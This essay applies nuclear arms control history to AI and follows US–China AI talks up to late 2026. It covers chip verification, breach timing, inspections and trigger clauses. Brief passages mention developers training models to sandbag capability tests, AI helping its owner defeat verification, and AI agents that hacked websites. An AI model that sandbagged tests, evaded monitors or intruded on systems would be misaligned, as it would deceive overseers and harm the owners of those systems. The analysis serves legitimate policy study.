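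The 2015 agreement with Iran included a procedure, which diplomats called "snapback", for restoring UN sanctions if Iran cheated. Normally the Security Council has to vote to impose sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed them. Under snapback, if a participant formally complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone.

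Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear agreement to the Senate as a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Congress then passed a law giving itself the right to vote the deal down. That September, 58 senators wanted to hold such a vote, but 42 Democrats blocked it. The deal survived with the support of those 42 senators, whereas a treaty would have needed 67.

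On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year while the Europeans tried to preserve some of its trade. From the summer of 2019 it exceeded them one at a time, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. President Biden's attempt to revive the agreement failed.

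By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites. In August Britain, France and Germany started the snapback procedure, which restored UN sanctions in late September. The United States and Iran were negotiating again in February 2026, with Oman as mediator, when the United States and Israel launched a second war on the 28th. Fighting over Iran was still on the agenda when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen that November.

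### Does staging protect anyone?

Staging protected well against the danger its designers had in mind, that the other side would take the benefits and not deliver. Iran received almost nothing in advance, and snapback worked ten years later despite Russian and Chinese objections. The United States spent about $400 million on the North Korean deal, mostly on oil, and the consortium never delivered a reactor.

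Neither the North Korean nor the Iranian deal was well protected against a change of government. North Korea's deal put the most valuable steps eight or nine years away. That gave its American opponents five congressional elections and two presidential ones in which to underfund or end it, and gave North Korea time to develop a second route to the bomb. Iran's deal moved faster, but the trade and investment Iran gained depended on banks and companies believing that sanctions would stay off, and many held back even before the United States left the deal in 2018. The snapback provision let Western powers restore UN sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Iran could punish an American exit only by rebuilding its enrichment programme. Keeping that option was a form of insurance, which is one reason Tehran refused to dismantle everything.

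Supporters of the two deals argue that they restrained both nuclear programmes while in force. North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. By American estimates, its two larger, unfinished reactors could together have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. They decayed during the freeze and North Korea never finished them, so this restraint outlasted the agreement. Iran's programme stayed within tight limits from the end of 2013 until the middle of 2019. In both countries, the most dangerous growth came after Washington had stopped meeting its commitments.

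Critics reply that the deals financed or hid a threat. The charge of hiding is strong for North Korea, which continued its enrichment work while inspectors were watching Yongbyon. Aid also helped the regime through a famine in the 1990s, though most of the food came outside the agreement. Iran's sanctions relief was far larger. Iran's central bank estimated the money it could use at about $30 billion, and the US Treasury estimated it at about $50 billion. Iran went on arming Hezbollah and supporting the Syrian government, as it had under sanctions. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive from a Tehran warehouse. It held detailed records of bomb work that Iran had done before 2003 and had always denied. Iran may have kept the records to use when the deal's limits expired.

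The archive is good evidence about Iran's past and perhaps its hopes, but it did not reveal a bomb programme running under the deal. Iran produced the 60% enriched uranium that caused alarm in 2025 only after the United States had left the deal. The critics have a better argument about the agreement's later years, when Iran could lawfully have built a large enrichment industry, supported by a recovered economy. Nobody can test that argument, because the agreement did not last long enough. Force damaged Iran's plants more than any clause of the agreement had, but after the strikes of June 2025 the inspectors could no longer say where the 60% uranium was.

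## What changes when the subject is advanced AI

Circumstances gave nuclear negotiators some advantages. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and officials could count them. Two governments owned nearly all the weapons and decided when to build, test and scrap them. New missiles took years to develop, so a treaty's terms still fit the forces it limited several years after it was signed. And after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, both sides knew what they wanted to avoid. Few of these advantages exist for advanced AI, and those that do come mostly from the chips that companies use to build it.

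### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

AI training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and satellites cannot detect it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check for themselves. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors could tell the SS-20 from the SS-25 by measuring neutrons. No comparable instrument can show whether a model is dangerous. Researchers have learned to read some of a model's inner workings, but not well enough to settle a dispute between two governments.

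Chips are much more like missiles. Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*).

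Private companies, not governments, own most of the chips and train the leading models. A government can order its companies to obey a treaty, but it first has to find out what they are doing, and they will lobby it about the terms. The companies therefore add more parties to the domestic side of the negotiation that Putnam describes.

AI also changes faster than treaties do. The inspection rules for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The SALT I talks took two and a half years. An AI agreement negotiated at that speed would describe models that companies had already replaced, perhaps more than once.

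The two sides also have no shared understanding of the harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading. The major powers have no comparable understanding of what would make AI stable or unstable. Governments will want a limit if they fear losing control of AI, but will want to go faster if they mainly fear falling behind.

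### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Almost every technology that states have limited also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two properties determine how much this matters. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, and it determines how closely the other side must look. Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy, and it determines how much an inspector also learns about other things. The paper codes 24 military technologies on both properties and compares the results with the history of attempts to limit them.

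| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian? | Widely used? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, from about 1970 | Yes | No | The superpowers agreed limits |
| Warships and aircraft | Yes | Yes | States agreed limits, with few or restricted inspections |
| Nuclear material | No | No | States agreed limits, with intrusive inspections |
| Anti-satellite weapons, from the 1970s | No | Yes | Three rounds of talks failed |

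Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets within a decade. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both kinds of launch, and the proposed freeze failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Coe and Vaynman credited reconnaissance satellites with making SALT I possible. Vaynman and Volpe add that missiles had by then become easier for those satellites to identify.

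The opposite happened with spacecraft. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and in 1978 Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American space shuttle in a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Inspections might have settled the dispute, but by then satellites guided conventional forces and carried commercial traffic, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the disclosures involved could create "an unacceptable risk".

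Vaynman and Volpe put AI in this last category, which they call the "dead zone", and expect attempts to control military AI to fail. The same model can serve a bank or an army, and the difference lies in code that neither would show a foreign inspector. AI is also likely to spread through most weapons and industries, so inspecting it would reveal much about a country's other forces. Inspectors at a nuclear plant, by contrast, learn little about those forces, which is why so many states let them in.

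This is the best theoretical argument against AI arms control, and it applies most strongly to limits on military uses. A ceiling on the size of training runs would cover civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors would only have to detect a large run, not work out what it was for. That removes much of the first problem but does nothing about the second, and the ceiling would also stop useful civilian work. We cannot tell from Vaynman and Volpe's data whether such a ceiling would work, because they left out components such as microprocessors, which are not weapons by themselves. They note that no agreement has limited the technologies they excluded, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them.

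### What an agreement could limit

Most proposals start with chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and divided the work into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, ensuring new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. They expect the first two to be technically feasible. Inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site as a last resort, and governments could track each new chip from a handful of factories.

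Finding hidden chips is much harder. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips and located the buildings that held 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones look increasingly like ordinary buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of searching for rogue data centres.

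Inspectors enforcing an AI treaty could miss secret sites, as nuclear inspectors did. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known case of a state diverting a significant amount of material from a plant under the IAEA's full safeguards. But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret plants that those safeguards missed. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report such plants. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed how close Iraq had come to a bomb, many states gave inspectors wider powers. The IAEA still learns of most suspect sites from intelligence agencies, and an AI inspectorate would probably depend on them too.

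Baker proposes keeping accounts of the chips at declared sites, much as the IAEA does for uranium. Every chip would have a unique number, and inspectors would pick numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. An inspector who checks 150 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If only 200 are gone, the chance falls to 26%.

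*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, exceeded the proposed limit, taking about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.

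Limits on training compute go out of date because better algorithms and data let companies get more from the same number of operations. SALT I had a similar gap, since it froze launchers while both sides kept adding warheads to each missile. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblower protections. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, and researchers can develop new ideas without a facility that anyone could inspect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check such restrictions, but warns that governments could misuse these methods and that evaders could learn from the published research.

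A treaty could also limit what models can do. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop when a model reaches a set score on a test of hacking ability. Such a rule addresses the danger more directly than a limit based on counting operations, but cheating would be easier, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the test or submit a weaker model.

Finally, governments could forbid particular uses of AI, above all letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement that people should oversee such decisions, but says governments have yet to work out what this means for each part of a nuclear command system. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, the United States has put such a rule into domestic law in section 1638 of its defence act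 for 2025. Nuclear powers are unlikely to let rivals examine their command software, so a treaty rule would have to do without inspection.

An agreement without inspections would not be unusual. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University looked at 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that about 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states should agree on behaviour they can observe instead of on what each may own. But nobody sees a violation until it has done its damage, which is a serious flaw in a rule about nuclear launches. The rule may still hold, because leaders have their own reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves. By contrast, the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which also had no inspections, on a large scale because it thought the weapons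 were worth having.

### How long a breach would take

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run at that limit takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × the number of chips) seconds. The table also shows the lower ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose. Its power figures are based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about a kilowatt per chip.

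| H100 chips | Power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 290 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1 gigawatt | 3 days | 42 minutes |

Companies now have Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, which does a little over twice as many operations a second at the same precision, so 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days. Companies are also building sites that draw a gigawatt. The shortest times are too optimistic, because a developer cannot spread a small run efficiently over a million chips, but even a run several times slower would finish within weeks.

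The Standing Consultative Commission of the 1970s met at least twice a year. With 100,000 H100s, a government could finish six banned training runs between one meeting and the next. An INF inspection team could take about 29 hours to reach a base after giving notice. At that speed, inspectors could catch a month-long run, but a three-day run would be nearly half over when they arrived, and somebody would first have to suspect it. The United States and Russia took more than three years to bring the 9M729 missile before the INF treaty's commission.

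In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, modest monitoring was enough when the cheater had a 10% chance of getting the weapon in each period, meaning the time between one opportunity to respond and the next. With the numbers otherwise the same, no deal holds once that chance passes about 28%, even if the other side detects every attempt, because the cheater too often has the weapon before anyone can respond. Negotiators cannot slow the chips down, but they can shorten the period by monitoring continuously and giving someone the authority to stop a run at once.

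Inspectors could also check for breaches afterwards if each chip kept a record that its owner could not alter. The record would prove a breach but not undo it. American satellites could confirm that the Soviets had dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar and the launchers whose removal was overdue, but a government that promised to delete a model could not prove that it had kept no copy.

A lower limit gives more protection if everyone keeps it, but the table also shows that it is much easier to break in secret. A hidden site with 1,000 chips, a tenth of what satellites reliably detect, could break the limit of 10²⁴ in a month but would need eight years to break a limit of 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues' rule about 16 chips is meant to prevent such secret violations, since 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. But the rule works only if inspectors can find groups of a few hundred chips,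 which draw no more power than a large shop.

### What an inspector might learn

A visit to a data centre is riskier for the host than a visit to a missile base, because someone who stole a model's weights would have the model, while someone who photographed a warhead would still have to build one. The training code and data are also valuable, and the chips in one building may do commercial work and military planning on the same day. Even disclosing a data centre's address would tell an enemy where to attack.

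Baker thinks governments could manage these risks because they have managed similar ones before. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. New START inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. But Baker says engineers would first have to develop ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about integration, these methods would probably have to protect much more than a warhead cover does.

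Engineers have several ideas. The simplest is to stay outside the machines and measure how much power they draw and how much data moves between them, since training and ordinary use tend to leave different patterns. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks so that a cheat who gets past one still faces the others. One of their methods is to rerun part of a declared job:

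1. The operator records what the chips did and hands over a fingerprint of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record later.
2. The inspectors choose a few stretches of the job at random.
3. A computer that both sides have examined repeats those stretches and reports only whether the results match.

The last step is the difficult one, because that computer handles the weights and data, and each side may suspect the other of tampering with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to reduce the need to trust that computer by taking fingerprints of everything that passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world. Inspectors would then watch one connection instead of thousands of chips, much as American inspectors watched the factory gate at Votkinsk.

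None of these methods has had trials like those that preceded the INF inspections, and a capable AI system might help its owner defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very hard to build checks that resist an opponent with such help. Nuclear inspectors never had this problem, since a missile cannot help its owner hide it. The danger is already practical, because monitoring software would have flaws and AI can already find flaws in software. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

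### What would start an inspection

A trigger clause specifies which events set off an inspection or other response. Under most arms treaties, one government must accuse another to start this process, and it may decide not to for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 inspection arrangements in 33 treaties, say that governments tend not to demand special inspections when the suspected state has a powerful protector. They propose a permanent network to monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, in which an unusual reading would automatically trigger an inspection.

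This would suit the speed of AI and spare governments from accusing each other. But the parties would have to agree in advance on what counts as unusual. A low threshold would keep sending inspectors to innocent sites, while a high one would let a careful cheat stay below it. Test-ban negotiators never settled the similar question of how many unexplained tremors warranted an inspection.

Past treaties offer limited guidance. In an Uppsala study of trigger clauses, Schwab asks whether nuclear agreements have a distinctive design that could carry over to AI. The study covers agreements since 1963 on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that the United States, Russia or China signed. These are the right governments to study, but signed agreements cannot show which triggers they refused. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* found that international bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections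 that treaties provide for, although they run only 21% of all the arrangements. That suggests governments prefer a neutral body for the most contentious inspections, though 13 is a small number and a right to inspect may never be used.

Under bilateral treaties, each side has nearly always sent its own inspectors. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would probably follow that pattern. Andersson Sundén and colleagues prefer a new international inspectorate because they think an AI treaty will need many members. They admit that such a body would struggle to hire. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

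### How the limits would end

Few proposals specify when a limit should be lifted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked for a precedent in arms control and environmental treaties and found none that defined success. The treaties set out how long they would last and how a member could leave. This mattered little for nuclear weapons, because few people wanted to use more of them. A limit on AI would hold back things that people want, such as new medicines, so governments will ask from the start what would end it.

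Finke weighs several conditions:

- A fixed date is easy to verify but says nothing about whether AI has become safe.
- A council of experts could judge that, but governments may not accept its verdict.
- A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence, and someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an accident.
- A test of whether people can make a model misbehave is more exact but still unreliable. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours without fully breaking a system's safeguards, and then members of the public did it within five days.

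Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

The four months' notice is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. The fastest large one so far took about four months, and the fastest planned one of a gigawatt will take twelve. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips for a very large run and started building, members that gave notice immediately would be free to respond by the time it was ready. START I required six months' notice and New START three, so four is not unusual. But this works only if members detect the construction as soon as it begins.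 A member could also prepare during the notice period and start a banned run the day it ends, when the others might have only days to react. Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically catch up.

Finke's limits would apparently lapse after five years unless the members agreed to extend them, so a government that wanted them gone would only have to refuse. The Iran deal's snapback clause avoided this weakness by making sanctions return by default. If Finke's limits continued by default, they would last longer, but fewer governments would sign.

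### The dispute over the analogy

Many specialists think the comparison with nuclear weapons misleads more than it helps. McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a debate between those who find it an important aid and those who think it distracts from what is new about AI. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it is worth knowing which methods worked for missiles but would fail for AI. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but any particular proposal still has to work for AI on its own terms.

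Dodge and Hochberg go further. Dodge is the critic of treaty-based arms control whose list of five fallacies appeared earlier, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a fraud, and inspectors counting models would not see the difference. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument. They also expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies cheated. They want the United States to move as fast as possible on AI and deny China chips, chip-making machines and access to cloud computing.

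Dodge and Hochberg are right about models, and anyone who proposes to limit military uses has to answer them, but they are less convincing about chips. They write that computing power is not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet their own policy depends on knowing where the chips go. If the United States can follow chips well enough to keep them from China, it can count many of them. Export controls do differ from a treaty in that they need no Chinese consent and no visits to Chinese data centres. But Dodge and Hochberg also report that the controls leak badly. Singapore has charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through the cloud. Such leaks would weaken a treaty as well as an embargo.

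It is plausible that China would cheat on any rule that nobody can check. Whether it would cheat on a rule that inspectors can check depends on what it would gain and how soon others would know, as was true of the Soviet Union. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that most successful agreements have had exceptions and violators, and that partial ones can still make war less likely or less cruel. This argument supports rules about military conduct better than it supports a ban on superintelligence, which a single successful breach might defeat.

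Dodge and Hochberg also say that China favours limits because it is behind and would use the time to catch up. Hatz's review contains the opposite worry, that a rival will reject any plan that locks in the leader's advantage, as Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan. Which is right depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling on training runs lets the country that is behind catch up with the leader, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead. A cap on chip production would preserve that lead, because the United States and its companies already own far more chips than China does. Negotiators could combine the two so that each side gave something up, much as Japan and the United States did in their 1922 naval bargain.

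## The US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They had also said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Neither had accepted any limit on the AI it could build. The talks started under President Biden, stopped when Trump returned to office, and resumed in 2026 as part of their trade negotiations.

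### From Woodside to Lima

In early November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, the United States and China joined more than two dozen other governments in declaring that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a hotline between the two capitals for AI emergencies.

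The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent a large delegation that included technical experts, while diplomats led the Chinese side. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. The Chinese soon turned the conversation to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

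The United States and China cooperated more easily at the United Nations, where less was at stake. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries use the technology. Neither resolution covered military AI.

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called this "a breaking of the seal". The statement covers much less than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A command system also includes the sensors that detect an attack and the computers that help officers interpret a warning. A president could keep full control of the decision and still launch because an AI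 system had raised a false alarm. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision.

China had suspended nuclear arms talks with Washington four months earlier over Taiwan. It could still agree to the Lima sentence because the sentence revealed nothing about Chinese forces and called for no further meetings.

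### The pause and the Mythos alarm

Sullivan says that he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that its members "didn't seem particularly interested". At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed the declaration and the United States refused.

The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic disclosed what its Mythos Preview model could do to other people's software. According to the Los Angeles Times, the model alarmed officials in both capitals, and they quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing. A senior American official said the channel's form and level of formality were still undecided. The contacts continued even though, in the same weeks, the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own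 models on the American models' answers.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The following Tuesday, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had made no formal announcement, although Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed the agreement in interviews. Two years earlier, the United States had been more eager for talks than China.

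China had reasons besides Mythos to want the dialogue. The summit was part of a wider easing of relations, in which the United States relaxed some chip controls and China suspended its controls on rare earths and other minerals until November. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor thought the new institutions might matter more than the trade deals, though they drew less attention. Fudan University (2026) placed the AI talks within the "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability" that the presidents had announced. If that relationship worsened, China would have less reason to continue the talks.

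The two sides did not meet for four months. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side in September and that China would spend the next month deciding which ministry's officials to send. The science ministry, the foreign ministry and the army would each have brought different knowledge and a different agenda. Trade officials eventually took on the talks.

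### What each government wrote in September

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Americans proposed a dialogue in which each side would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent described this as "moving from opaque to more transparency". China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry may have meant the first within the trade talks, since the two sides had already held AI talks in Geneva.

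The presidents met from 23 to 25 September. On the 26th both governments published accounts that largely agree. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as a single page with little detail.

| Point | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Artificial intelligence | Super intelligence, or "SI" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
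| Next exchange | In November | "By November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Beijing did not adopt the term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI" throughout, as did the foreign ministry. The difference probably has no practical effect yet, because Trump's officials use the new name for all AI. It would matter in a binding text. Most specialists reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and no company has said it has one, so a government could argue that an incident with an ordinary model fell outside the agreement.

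In a separate account of the leaders' meeting, the Chinese government wrote that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the American political scientist Lonergan (2026) reads the first phrase as an echo of the Lima sentence. The phrase is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers all AI, but vaguer because it does not specify any decision that a human must make.

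Neither government has published a definition of an "incident". Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. SALT I similarly left "heavy" missiles undefined.

### How an incident warning might work

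AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, have already caused the kind of incident the channel is meant to handle. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that no attack was under way. He thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction.

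The transparency-security trade-off appears even in a channel that limits no weapons. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The company has to notice and tell its own government, although it may fear lawsuits. Washington then has to decide what to tell Beijing. A convincing message would describe which machines the agent entered and how, so that Chinese engineers could check the account against their own records. But it would also teach them a method of breaking in that might work on American networks. A vague message would avoid that risk, but the Chinese engineers couldn't verify it.

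The risk reduction centres of 1987 had an easier job because they mostly carried notices of missile launches, which each government planned and carried out with its own forces. Officials in Washington may hear of an AI incident after the Chinese victim does. A warning also helps only if somebody in Beijing has the authority to reply, and Chinese officers on the military hotlines have often lacked it.

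### November 2026

In a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) gives much the same account. He proposed no limits for either side. In September Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

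Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of their three-way meeting with Putin. They talked for about an hour, despite new American restrictions on chips and allegations of Chinese spying involving the chip company Nvidia. Beijing called the allegations groundless. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi that as long as they were both in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

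In a television appearance the next day, Bessent announced a new understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first version would require a human to take part even when a drone chooses a single target. The second would let the drone choose by itself and forbid only something like an AI system starting a war.

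Chinese officials have confirmed neither version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Xinhua's account alongside Bessent's. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or how it would be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

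It is therefore weaker evidence than the Lima sentence of what China has accepted. An American official who relied on Bessent's broader version could repeat Khrushchev's mistake of 1962, when he took an informal remark about inspections for an offer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the principle but told VOA that governments have to define which decisions stay in human hands, because otherwise commanders under pressure may come to rely on what the machine recommends. He added that the Chinese army wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies, and requiring a human to approve each step slows those decisions.

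### Did the promised exchange take place?

The public record does not settle this. When China's commerce ministry reviewed its recent dealings with the Americans on 19 November, it mentioned a trade council meeting held by video on 13 November and a farm group that would soon meet, but no AI session (Global Times, *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for the AI dialogue. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month.

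Neither government seems to have made an announcement about the AI session afterwards, and no account of who attended or what they discussed seems to have appeared. The Korea Times did, however, list the dates of the two militaries' November meetings on crisis communication and safety at sea. The officials may have postponed the AI session or met without saying so. They may also have decided that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was enough, since Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue and the White House had promised only an "exchange".

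A delay of a few weeks would matter little in itself. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. But this was the first deadline the two governments had set themselves, and a government that had met it would have had good reason to say so.

### Scientists and companies

Unofficial talks on AI began before the official ones. In 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and national security. It brought together retired officers and former diplomats, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They discussed which military uses of AI the two countries might rule out, including attacks on nuclear command systems. In 2023 staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva, though the meetings were not publicly known until January 2024.

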